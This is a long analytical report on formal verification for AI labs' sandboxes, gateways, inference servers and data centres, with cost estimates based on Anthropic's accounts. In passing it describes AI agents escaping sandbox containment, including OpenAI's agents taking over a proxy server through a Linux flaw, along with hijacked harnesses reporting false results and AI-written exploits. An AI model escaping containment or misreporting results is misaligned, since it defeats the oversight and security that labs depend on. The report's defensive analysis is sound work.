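| Customer-facing interface | 20 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 160 | 0.08 |
| Agent harness | 20 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 560 | 0.04 |
| Container runtime | 100 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 500 | 0.03 |
| gVisor | 200 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| Inference server | 500 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 7,000 | 0.002 |
| GPU driver | 1,000 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.001 |
| Linux kernel | 20,000 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 100,000 | 0.0003 |

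Only the sizes of Linux and seL4 are published counts, both from Heiser. The sizes of Firecracker, gVisor, the container runtime, the inference server and the GPU driver are estimates that could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Laboratories write most of the remaining components themselves, so those rows use the size that a simple, purpose-built version might have. The values for exposure, damage, u and r are judgments.

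The first row is a program that looks for paths from a sandbox to the internet. Most laboratories don't have one, but it belongs in the table because a proof of the network policy would have mattered in most of the 2026 incidents. The program would be short and would seldom change. Its u is 2 because someone has to check that the list of connections matches the real network.

The grader is short but takes a lot of work to verify, because each new test brings its own scoring rule. With an r of 2, people write the equivalent of two new proofs a year. A laboratory could reduce this work by verifying one fixed program that passes the scoring rule only the submission and the reference answers.

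### How far to trust the scores

The order of the top six rows is unreliable. The policy checker scores five times as high as the isolation kernel, but changing a few of the guesses about size and exposure could reverse their order. The gap between the gateway and Linux, about 30,000 to one, is too large for any plausible change to the guesses to close. If proof effort grows with the square of size, as the study of the seL4 proofs suggests, that gap is even wider.

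The order depends mostly on cost, because E × D can vary by a factor of 25 at most, while C varies by a factor of almost 40,000. A scale from 1 to 5 also understates differences in damage. A false score may mean that a laboratory has to repeat a test, while stolen weights could cost it billions of dollars. A laboratory that measured D in dollars would probably rank weight storage first.

Easier proofs could also change the order. If AI made code length irrelevant, so that C was only u × (1 + 3r), the isolation kernel would come first with a score of 19, ahead of the gateway with 16. Linux would rise to 5. The agent harness would come last with 0.7, because easier proofs don't help much when nobody can say what to prove and the requirements change every month. So the case for verifying a gateway and a small kernel holds under either assumption, and the case against verifying the harness gets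 stronger.

A more serious weakness is that the rule treats each component separately, although an attacker needs only one way out. Suppose a sandbox has two independent exits, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year. The chance that at least one fails is 19 per cent. Proving the first secure reduces that to 10 per cent, and proving the second reduces it to zero, so the second proof removes slightly more risk than the first, even if the second component had the lower score. With ten such exits, the chance starts at 65 per cent, and one proof lowers it only to 61 per cent. A laboratory should close most of the exits before it pays for any proof.

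### Why a small gateway can come before a large kernel

The gateway and the Linux kernel are equally exposed and allow the same damage, but the gateway's job is much narrower, and most of its specification fits in one sentence. Linux manages memory, files, devices and thousands of programs, and no document specifies exactly what it should do in every case.

The gateway also has a worse record, since most of the coding flaws in OpenAI's July incident were in its package proxy. A laboratory could not verify a commercial proxy of that size, so it would have to write a small gateway with only the features its tests need.

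A verified gateway is only as safe as the kernel under it. Once OpenAI's agents took over the proxy's server through a flaw in Linux, a proof about the proxy would have been worthless. This is a reason to run the gateway on its own machine with a small verified kernel. seL4 would suit this job better than most, because the LionsOS tests showed that a single core can handle heavy network traffic. If inspecting requests made the gateway too slow, a laboratory could add more machines.

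A complete proof of Firecracker would still leave part of Linux in the trusted computing base. Firecracker is hundreds of times smaller than Linux, which makes it look like a middle way, but it does not isolate virtual machines by itself. Edera, which sells a rival product, points out that microVM systems of this kind commonly use KVM, a hypervisor that runs as a module in the Linux kernel.

Partial proofs of Firecracker already exist. *Kani*, a paper on an automatic checker for Rust programs, reports that Firecracker's developers run proofs on every code change. The checker first checks basic safety properties without annotations, and developers can then add specifications to prove more. This approach is sensible for code that changes often, because the developers prove only properties that a tool can recheck automatically, which keeps r low.

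### What to confine instead

GPU drivers are a poor target for a proof because the proof would need a mathematical model of the chip the driver controls, including the chip's own memory and internal software. Each new generation of chips would need a new model.

Work on verifying the programs that run on GPUs has at least begun. Alcides Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, mentions a start-up, SF-Tensor, which is formalising NVIDIA's PTX in Lean. PTX is a low-level language for GPU programs, so formalising it could help prove that a program multiplies matrices correctly. Such a proof would not show that the driver keeps two customers' data apart.

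Confining the driver costs much less than verifying it. A laboratory can run the driver in a separate virtual machine and configure the hardware so that the GPU can access only that machine's memory. A flaw in the driver then endangers the data on that GPU but not the rest of the server. The laboratory can also give each GPU to one customer at a time, though this is somewhat less efficient. In most agent tests, the model runs outside the sandbox, so a simpler option is to give the sandbox no GPU, which keeps the driver out of the model's direct reach.

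Agent harnesses need to be confined because they change constantly and have no clear specification. A harness can run in a separate virtual machine with a short-lived token and no internet access except through the gateway. An attacker who took over the harness could then misuse little beyond the tools for that one test.

A hijacked harness can still call any tool it has access to and can report a false result. One remedy is to have a separate program, a gate, decide which tool calls to allow. The harness would send each call to the gate, which would check it against the list for the current task and refuse anything not on it. The gate might need only a few hundred lines of code, which would not change when somebody rewrote the prompts. It would belong near the top of the table, while the harness would stay near the bottom.

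### Verified parts that already exist

Using someone else's finished proof has a much lower C, because the laboratory pays only for adopting it. SeKVM, the Linux hypervisor with a verified core, is attractive in principle because it keeps KVM's functions. Its developers aimed to make small changes to the existing software, which has more than two million lines, counting the parts of Linux that KVM depends on. But a laboratory would have to maintain the modified hypervisor and its proof as Linux changed, and few laboratories have the staff for that.

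Verified cryptography is the easiest part to adopt. A routine that encrypts or signs data has an exact mathematical definition, so u is 1, and it may not change for years. Verified code can also be faster. *Isabelle/HOL*, an article from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, reports that verified code made digital signatures on its Graviton2 processors up to 94 per cent faster. In an example from Fonseca's post, the company Harmonic used its AI agent Aristotle on a C library for arithmetic with very large numbers. The agent fixed bugs and proved a faster version equivalent to the original.

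Even so, the code that calls the routines needs attention, since most of the bugs in the disputed encryption libraries were in unverified code.

### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

The strongest candidate for the isolation layer is the Nitro Isolation Engine, which Amazon announced in December 2025 and now runs on all its rented servers with Graviton5 processors. Amazon moved the code that isolates virtual machines from its hypervisor into a small separate program underneath. The rest of the hypervisor can't access a customer's memory directly and must go through this program. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* credits this split and the use of a restricted form of the Rust language with making it possible to formally verify the engine.

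In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, a message to other researchers, Mulligan (2025) explains that the team designed the program for verification from the first line of code. They defined μRust, a subset of Rust with a precise mathematical meaning, and did the main proofs in Isabelle. They used two other tools to prove that the program's locks, which stop several processor cores from changing the same data at once, are correct. seL4's single-core proof doesn't have to cover such locks.

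The team proved the functional correctness of the operations covered, and confidentiality and integrity between virtual machines. The confidentiality proof excludes information that the specification allows to leave a virtual machine.

In a 2026 conference talk, Chong, Dockins and colleagues give a narrower scope for the proof than Mulligan's announcement, which describes correctness "for all operations". The proof currently covers the main requests for creating and managing virtual machines, power management, various utility requests and some handling of memory faults and similar events. They still have to verify the management of PCI devices and the virtual interrupt controller. GPUs and network cards are usually PCI devices, so a laboratory that attaches a GPU to a virtual machine would depend on code outside the proof.

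Saidi, a vice-president at Amazon Web Services, writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware. Saidi also says the company plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Until that inspection happens, customers have to rely on Amazon's account of what the specification contains.

The effort can only be estimated from the size of the models and proofs, which came to 260,000 lines in December 2025 and about 330,000 in 2026. At the seL4 team's rate of 15,000 lines per person-year, 330,000 lines would take 22 person-years, and at the CertiKOS developers' rate they would take seven. Both estimates are uncertain because the total includes models as well as proofs, and because Amazon's team wrote its own automation. Amazon's accounts of the proof don't report how fast the program runs either. Customers can measure that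 by running the same test on Graviton5 and on their present servers, but the processors also differ, so they would learn little about any slowdown caused by verification.

Renting a server gives a laboratory this proof for far less than it would cost to build anything similar. But the proof covers isolation between Amazon's instances, so if the laboratory puts 500 sandboxes in one instance, their isolation from one another is unproven. It would have to rent one instance for each sandbox, or at least one for each test to keep agents in different tests apart. Graviton processors also use the Arm instruction set, so tests built around programs for Intel and AMD processors would not run on them without translation.

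### Proofs about inference

The inference server scores only 0.002, mostly because it is large and changes often. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) shows that a narrower claim about the server can still be worth proving. ZDR stands for zero data retention, a provider's promise not to keep what customers send. Evaluators need such promises too, because a private test loses its value if the questions leak to the people training the next model.

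Several providers broke this promise in 2026. In November, the security company Dragos reported evidence of privacy failures at several of them. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, then removed 125 services from its list of those that keep no data. MiniMax acknowledged that its security system had saved links from customers' prompts and later opened them.

Confidential computing solves part of the problem. A chip can sign a report that identifies the software it has loaded, and the customer can check the report before sending anything. But the report doesn't show what the software does. An approved program could return the right answer and also log the prompt. Kang and collaborators audited six such systems and found nine recurring kinds of failure. In some cases, the check passed even though the server ran a different model from the one the customer requested.

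Kang's project, Confine, uses proofs to fill this gap in two ways. The first is a proof about Verity, a new service designed to be verified. Verity runs Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. The proof shows that a successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it returns through the encrypted channel of the customer who asked.

Isolation between customers is a stronger property than memory safety. While a model writes an answer, the server keeps intermediate results in a cache. Suppose the server reuses that memory for the next customer and reads one old entry by mistake. The program is allowed to access that memory, so the read doesn't violate memory safety, but the second customer's answer now depends on the first customer's text.

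Bastion, the other design, uses an unmodified copy of llama2.c, an existing compact program for running Llama 2 models. Its developers proved that the compiled program cannot create, change or delete files and can write output only to one private channel. The proof holds for any weights in the supported format, including those of a model trained to leak data. Any program that reads from the private channel must still meet the same guarantee itself.

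Neither design comes close to a commercial server, which handles many customers in one batch and spreads a large model over many GPUs. Bastion's approach is probably more useful for a laboratory, because proving that a server writes only to one channel doesn't require specifying how a language model computes its answers. New features would also often leave the claim unchanged. In the table's terms, u falls to 1 and r also falls, but L remains high.

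*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a larger project now under way to build inference software with machine-checked guarantees, with collaborators at Imperial College London and EPFL. ARIA, a British research funding agency, pays for the project and asks its teams for production-ready components. The threats Keystone aims to address include attacks that stop the service and leaks between customers who share a GPU. If it succeeds, the inference server's low score will be out of date, at least for laboratories willing to switch to new software.

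### What other rankings put first

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that people can't fully monitor what AI agents do, and that proofs help even if they cover only the parts people can define formally. It also expects AI coding agents to make proofs affordable for many more components. These points support a selective approach like the table's, but the agenda doesn't identify which component to verify first.

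*Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas of research on AI reliability and security for importance and tractability, each out of 5, and multiplied the two ratings. Monitoring AI agents scored 19.7 out of 25, and testing their hacking ability scored 19.1. Six of the ten most promising areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities. The experts considered access control, supply-chain security and the protection of weights important, but doubted that spending $10 million on them would achieve much in two years.

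The two methods are similar, because tractable problems are cheap to solve. But the survey's scale stops at 5, which hides most of the difference in cost. A gateway with a tractability of 5 would score higher than Linux with 1 by a factor of five instead of 30,000. The survey also rated whole fields of research, and an intractable field can contain a small program that is tractable. For example, writing a gateway that fetches packages only from approved hosts is a small part of the vast task of securing a supply chain of 11,508 packages. The survey also predates the cheap AI-written proofs, so its doubts about tractability may be out of date.

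### RAND's secure data centre

*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, goes further than either ranking and proposes a complete design for a data centre that protects trained models from the most capable governments. The centre is divided into strictly separated partitions, and data passes between them through one-way links called data diodes and through formally verified protocols. The design keeps every component to the minimum its purpose requires and uses formal methods for the ones that need high assurance. RAND believes existing technology is enough to build such a centre.

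A data diode is a link whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. One diode could carry requests in, and another could carry answers out. No software flaw can reverse a diode, so guaranteeing its direction doesn't require verified software. A compromised server could still hide pieces of the weights in its answers, but limiting the speed of the outgoing link would slow the leak. At one megabit a second, the link could carry about 30,000 tokens of text each second, enough for hundreds of users, but would take three months to carry a terabyte of weights. A verified filter on that link could reduce the leak further by rejecting anything that isn't in the expected format.

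Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices in their March slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*: fixed software, no networking, a custom design and as few people on site as possible. They first listed the losses they wanted to prevent, then removed every step and feature the data centre could do without. They see "limited upside" in adding controls to a general-purpose system.

These priorities match the top of the table. RAND's partitions serve the same purpose as the small isolation kernel, its diodes enforce part of the network policy in hardware, and its verified protocols correspond to the gateway. But RAND changes the system before deciding what to prove. If the software is fixed, r is 0, which would cut the inference server's cost from 7,000 to 1,000 but raise its score only to 0.012. If a purpose-built server also needed just 5,000 lines, its score would be 1.2, higher than the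 grader's. Removing features would therefore raise the inference server's score more than freezing its code.

RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design would be better suited to protecting a laboratory's most valuable model weights than to running its evaluations, because an evaluation team adds tools every week and some of its tests need packages from the internet. The team could still use the one-way link for its logs, so that records leave the sandbox's network and nothing can come back to change them.

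## What would a verified stack cost a lab, and could it compete?

RAND's data centre would be relatively cheap to verify because it does so little. A laboratory that keeps testing and selling new models needs more software, and the amount largely determines whether it can afford the proofs. Over three years, the cost is:

total = W × P × (1 + 3r) + A + 3 × h × K

P is the human work on specifications and proofs, in person-years, and W is the cost of one person-year. As in the ranking of components, r is the share of that work that people must redo each year. A is the bill for AI tokens. K is the yearly cost of the machines that run the verified software, and h is the fraction by which the software slows them down.

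### Spending and wages

Anthropic is a good test case because it has published its accounts in preparation for selling shares. Its operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.5 billion in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The revenues and operating losses in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) imply expenses of $34.5 billion for the first nine months. If fourth-quarter expenses match the third quarter's, the total for 2026 will be $52 billion. This total excludes the much larger paper losses the company recorded as its convertible notes rose in value.

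Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That was 53 per cent of its operating expenses for the period. The same share of $52 billion would be about $27 billion.

Cape Fear Advisors reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025. The figure became public through a journalist rather than an official filing.

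Wages are harder to establish. The seL4 costs on microkerneldude, under $400 a line and 1.4 person-years per thousand lines, imply at most $286,000 per person-year, and the team's 2014 paper implies about half that. Academics earn less. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) lists top salaries for full professors from €63,000 in Malta to €114,000 in Denmark. An AI laboratory has to outbid other technology companies for the same few people, so this estimate assumes $500,000 per person-year, including overheads.

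| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's operating expenses in 2026 | $52 billion | Nine months measured, fourth quarter assumed |
| Anthropic's compute in 2026 | $27 billion | First half measured, rest assumed |
| Cost of a person-year | $500,000 | Assumed |
| Proof effort by hand | 1.3 person-years per thousand lines | Measured on seL4 |
| Size of the existing stack | 40 million lines | Half from a published count, half assumed |
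| Size of a purpose-built TCB | 50,000 lines | Assumed |
| Work redone each year, existing stack | 50% | Assumed |
| Work redone each year, purpose-built TCB | 20% | Assumed |
| Human work with AI-written proofs | 15 person-years | Partly scaled from seL4, mostly assumed |
| Tokens for one complete AI-written proof | $4 million | Scaled from an estimate for a small library |
| Machines that run the verified software | $1 billion a year | Assumed |
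| Slowdown of those machines | 5% | Assumed |

### Proving the software laboratories use now

The estimate includes 20 million lines for Linux and another 20 million for GPU drivers, container software, the inference server and the libraries they depend on. That is small compared with the 392 million lines of a typical AI stack.

Verifying Linux's 40 million lines at seL4's rate would take 52,000 person-years, or about 3,000 years for the 17 people who worked on seL4. The proof would cost $26 billion, and because Linux changes constantly, keeping it valid would cost another $13 billion a year. Over three years the total would be $65 billion, or $22 billion a year, which is 42 per cent of Anthropic's spending.

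These estimates assume that effort grows in proportion to size. If it grows with the square of size, as the study of the seL4 proofs suggests, the proof would take about 240 million person-years and the yearly cost would be nearly 2,000 times what Anthropic spends.

Even the lower figure is out of reach, because Anthropic would have to employ an average of 43,000 proof engineers. It could in theory pay $22 billion a year for a while, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

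AI-written proofs might eventually change this, but the earlier extrapolations of the token cost of proving that Linux never crashes range from $12 million to $630 billion, which is too wide a range to plan with.

### A small system proved by hand

A laboratory could instead write a small trusted computing base for the purpose. The seven highest-scoring components in the ranking total about 21,000 lines. A limit of 50,000 lines leaves room for a minimal inference server, drivers, encryption and virtual machine management. Such software can be compact. The network driver in LionsOS, for example, is 569 lines long.

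If the 50,000 lines divide into six independent modules about the size of seL4, at 11 person-years each, the proof takes about 65 person-years. If they form one tightly connected program and effort grows with the square of size, it takes about 380. A real system would probably fall in between. If the interfaces between modules made the specifications 50% longer, the six modules would need about 146 person-years.

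Including three years of upkeep, the divided system takes 104 person-years and costs $52 million, while the undivided one takes 608 person-years and costs $304 million. Using the existing seL4 proof for the kernel would save about 11 person-years, plus the upkeep on that work, if the lab could accept seL4's limits on processor cores.

The laboratory would also have to pay for extra capacity to make up for the slowdown. In most agent tests, the slowdown affects only the ordinary servers that run sandboxes, gateways and similar services, not the GPUs. If those servers cost $1 billion a year and the verified software slows them by 5 per cent, the extra capacity costs about $50 million a year. The assumed 5 per cent is well below the 20 per cent in an earlier example because it excludes the slowdown that virtual machines already cause.

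### The same system with proofs written by AI

When AI writes the proofs, people mostly write and review specifications. At seL4's ratio of specification to code, 50,000 lines of code would need about 29,000 lines of specification. The seL4 specifications took seven months, so at the same rate, specifications for 50,000 lines of code would take 3.5 person-years. Tolmach and Klaus write that seL4 took "years of expert work on specification before a single proof mattered". That is hard to reconcile with seven months unless they are counting the kernel's design.

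Reviewing is quicker than writing. At 100 lines an hour, one person can read all 29,000 lines in about 290 hours, so having five people read everything twice would take about 1.5 person-years. Modelling the hardware, sabotaging the code to test the specifications, and directing the AI agents would take another ten person-years. The total is 15 person-years. Three years of upkeep would raise it to 24 person-years, at a cost of $12 million for all 24.

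The cost of tokens is less certain. The earlier estimate was $242 to prove that 391 lines of C never crash. Proving the same for 50,000 lines would cost about $31,000 if the cost grows in proportion to the number of lines, or about $4 million if it grows with the square of that number.

The $242 figure may be too high, judging by one user's bill. On the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, the user posted a breakdown of about 105 million tokens spent on a proof, which cost $234 in total. Re-reading cached text accounted for 97 per cent of the input. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, the same session would cost about $42, but the user wasn't sure the count was right.

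The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is evidence for the opposite conclusion. Anthropic reports that producing it took about six billion output tokens, more than 450 for every line of the finished proof. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* prices those tokens at $300,000. The mathematician in the title had £1 million and five years for the same task. If 50,000 lines of C were verified in the repetitive style of the cJSON proof, the proof would be about 80 million lines long. If each line took as many tokens as in the Fermat proof, writing it would cost $1.8 million.

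The estimate uses $4 million in tokens per proof, because functional correctness and isolation should be harder to prove than the absence of crashes. It includes the initial proof and one complete new proof every year, so tokens cost $16 million over three years.

| System and method | Average staff | Proofs and upkeep over three years | Slowdown over three years | Cost per year | Share of Anthropic's 2026 spending |
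|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing stack, effort in proportion to size | 43,000 | $65 billion | none | $22 billion | 42% |
| Existing stack, effort with the square of size | 200 million | $300 trillion | none | $100 trillion | nearly 2,000 times |
| Small system by hand, divided | 35 | $52 million | $150 million | $67 million | 0.13% |
| Small system by hand, undivided | 203 | $304 million | $150 million | $151 million | 0.29% |
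| Small system, proofs by AI | 8 | $28 million | $150 million | $59 million | 0.11% |

The cost of the small system with AI-written proofs would equal 0.17 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 costs. The percentages for Anthropic will probably fall as its spending rises. It has $69.8 billion in commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), and most of its commitments are for compute.

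AI saves surprisingly little money if the system divides well. It cuts the cost of proofs and upkeep from $52 million to $28 million, but the slowdown costs the same with or without AI. If the system doesn't divide, AI cuts the cost of proofs and upkeep by a factor of 11. In both cases, AI greatly reduces the number of experts the laboratory needs.

### Which input changes the answer most

For the existing stack, the law of growth matters most, changing the cost estimate by a factor of more than 4,000. The next table shows the small system's cost per year, in millions of dollars, when one input changes at a time. The starting points are $67 million by hand, for the divided system, and $59 million with AI.

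| Input | Range | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a person-year | $250,000 to $2 million | 59–119 | 57–71 |
| Size | 20,000 to 200,000 lines | 57–119 | 52–151 |
| Human work redone each year | 10% to 100% | 64–93 | 59–65 |
| Complete new AI proofs each year | 1 to 12 | – | 59–103 |
| Slowdown | 0 to 20% | 17–217 | 9–209 |
| Machines affected | $1 billion to $27 billion | 67–1,367 | 59–1,359 |

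The cost depends more on the slowdown and the number of machines it affects than on anything to do with proofs. Quadrupling the cost of a person-year to $2 million adds $52 million a year to the hand-written version, while slowing all of Anthropic's compute by 5 per cent, instead of only the sandbox servers, adds $1.3 billion.

The $1 billion for affected machines is also the least certain input. It is about 4 per cent of Anthropic's compute, and nothing in the published accounts confirms that share. If the sandbox servers cost only $100 million a year, the AI version would cost $14 million a year in total.

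A lab should therefore keep verified software away from the path between a server and its GPUs. Across $27 billion of compute, even the 1.7 per cent slowdown calculated earlier for a GPU driver on seL4 would cost $460 million a year, almost 50 times the cost of the AI-written proofs.

The most important number is how much longer evaluations would take on the verified stack. A lab could measure this before hiring anyone to write proofs, by building a prototype without them and running last month's evaluations on it. That might take a few engineers a couple of months, and it would be a more useful first step than negotiating token prices or salaries.

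### What competitive means

A verified stack is competitive if a lab that adopts it can keep up with rivals that don't. Its cost, the delays it adds to releases and the limits it puts on researchers must all be small enough to allow that.

A lab could easily afford the small system. According to Nolan, lower prices and discounts reduced the growth in Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Anthropic accepted that reduction as a normal part of business, and it was nine times the yearly cost of the hand-proved system. A nonprofit evaluator could not pay $28 million for proofs. But a finished proof costs almost nothing to copy, so five organisations that split the cost of the same system would each pay less than $6 million over three years.

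Delaying model releases could cost a lab much more than the proofs. Anthropic's sales were about $184 million a day in the third quarter. If a new model raised sales by 10 per cent, the company would lose about $18 million for each day of delay. It would save little by waiting because, according to EconoTimes, some of its compute contracts require payment even for unused capacity. If six releases a year each slipped by two days, the loss would be about $220 million, more than three times the yearly cost of the small system proved by hand.

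Delay may hurt a laboratory more than lost sales suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as an admission that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models speed up its own research. Rijo reports that Anthropic also tells investors it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A week of waiting puts a laboratory further behind when progress is faster.

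A proof about the sandbox stays valid for every new model, so a laboratory can finish it months before a model exists and use the same stack for every release. Proofs delay testing only when a test requires changing the stack, such as adding a new way to reach an outside service. The laboratory can run all the other tests while it works on the new proof. For the remaining test, it may have to choose between waiting for the proof and using unproved code, a choice that a rival without proofs would not face.

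The cost of restricting researchers is the hardest to estimate. The restrictions in RAND's design would make ordinary research very slow. The small system would be less strict, but researchers would still have to bring packages in through a narrow gateway, and they couldn't add a feature to the system in an afternoon.

A lab that budgets only for proofs could easily overlook what may be its largest expense, researchers' lost time. Suppose 1,000 researchers use the stack and each costs $500,000 a year. If the restrictions take up an hour of an eight-hour day, the lost time is worth $62 million a year, more than the entire cost of the AI-proved system. Losing even 45 minutes a week each would cost as much as the AI-written proofs.

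A lab can limit this loss by using the strict system only for dangerous tests, such as those of hacking ability, and a more flexible one for routine work. But people under deadline pressure may classify a dangerous test as routine. A written rule about which models and tasks need the strict system would help, though verifying the software can't ensure that people follow the rule.

### Ordinary security and the cost of an incident

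Twenty security engineers at $500,000 each cost $10 million a year, about the same as the AI-written proofs without the slowdown. If a laboratory could afford only one, it should hire the engineers. Ordinary precautions would probably have prevented most of the 2026 incidents, and someone has to maintain settings and monitor logs even if every component has a proof.

But ordinary security protects less as attacks get cheaper. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic turned a known flaw in the Linux kernel into full control of a machine in under a day, for less than $2,000 in tokens. In another test, Claude Mythos Preview started from known crashes in Firefox and produced a working exploit in 181 of 250 trials, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 managed two. Anthropic designed and ran that test. It also removed some of the browser's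 defences, so the rate against a complete browser would be lower.

*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from the formal methods company Galois, concludes that security may no longer depend on racing to patch the next flaw, because AI can automate proofs. That is plausible for a 2,000-line gateway but not yet true of the Linux kernel, so a lab with a verified gateway would still have to patch most of its software quickly.

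Whether proofs pay for themselves depends on what an incident costs, and published figures vary enormously. Bernardi and colleagues cite an analysis of 606 software failures that caused $1.7 trillion in losses, an average of $2.8 billion each. They also cite an average cost of nearly $1 million per attack on the servers that translate internet names into addresses. A week without sales would cost Anthropic about $1.3 billion in revenue.

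If an incident would cost $1 billion and has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $100 million a year. A proof of a component would have mattered in one of the seven incidents of 2026. If proofs prevented one incident in seven, they would save about $14 million a year. That is more than the $9 million a year for AI-written proofs, but much less than the $59 million that includes the slowdown.

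A proof of the network policy would have mattered in five of the other six incidents. Preventing six in seven would save $86 million a year, enough to pay for the small system whether people or AI wrote the proofs, provided the system could be divided into modules. But this estimate credits proofs with preventing incidents that ordinary precautions could also have prevented. A laboratory that already tests its network properly would gain less.

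Theft of model weights could be far more expensive. If a theft cost $10 billion, the AI-proved system would pay for itself by reducing the yearly chance of theft by 0.6 percentage points. Nobody can measure that small a change in the chance of such a rare event, so the decision depends on judging who might try to steal the weights and how.

### Are experts and slow changes the real price?

A sceptic could accept these figures and still object that the main obstacle is a shortage of experts, not money. Very few people can write specifications and proofs, and a laboratory that offered twice the salary would mostly hire them away from other projects. Each change to the software would also have to wait for these experts. A small team that understood its own sandbox and could repair it in an hour might be safer than one that waited a month for a proof.

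The history of hand-written proofs supports the claim about experts. Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes an effort to verify the library that comes with Rust. In the first year, contributors wrote 725 test-like programs for the checker Kani and more than 50 proofs with another tool. Around October 2025, growth in the hand-written contracts, which specify what each function must do, levelled off with only a small fraction of the library's tens of thousands of functions covered. A tool that automatically generates programs for Kani then raised the number of these programs about tenfold.

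AI has further reduced the need for experts. category.xyz reports that its proof about transaction fees took four person-weeks to write by hand in July 2025. The company would now expect AI agents to do more than 95 per cent of that work, leaving about one working day for people. This is a guess about redoing a proof whose difficulties the company already knows.

The experts still needed are those who can tell whether a specification is right, because AI is still unreliable at that. Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark in which AI models wrote specifications of real distributed systems. The specifications scored nearly 100 per cent on syntax but only about 46 per cent on agreement with the code. When asked to specify part of the database Etcd, Claude essentially reproduced the specification in the appendix of a well-known paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do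 with Etcd. In another study, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

The objection is right about reviewers, but AI-written proofs reduce the number needed. With them, the small system needs an average of eight people, compared with 35 for hand-written proofs if the system divides into modules and 203 if it doesn't. Finding eight is difficult but possible. Labs could also share reviewers, since a specification of a package gateway contains few commercial secrets.

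Using AI agents is a different remedy for slow changes. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports on a formal-methods specialist's experience building software alone with a large group of them. The paper agrees that changing requirements used to mean redoing much of the verification. It argues that at AI speed verification saves work instead of adding it, because a person can't read code as fast as agents write it and needs the proof checker to know which changes are safe. The author doesn't claim that others would get the same results, and an expert working alone avoids the meetings and disagreements that slow a lab down.

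The argument fits evaluation software well because AI already writes most of the code at leading laboratories. Without proofs, someone has to review each AI-written change to the gateway by reading it. Once the gateway has proofs, an edit that doesn't alter the specification needs only a new proof, which the agents can find overnight.

The cost of such changes depends on how well the system divides into modules, even when no person writes any of the proof. A team that changes the stack 50 times a year would pay $200 million for tokens if every change required a new proof of all 50,000 lines. If the changes affected only a 2,000-line gateway, and cost still grew with the square of size, each new proof would cost about $6,400 and all 50 would cost $320,000.

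Changes to the specification are slower. If a test requires the gateway to accept a new kind of request, someone has to decide what that request may contain and what a model could do with it. A careful team would spend a day or two on this even without proofs. Teams in a hurry often skip this step, but a verified stack would require it.
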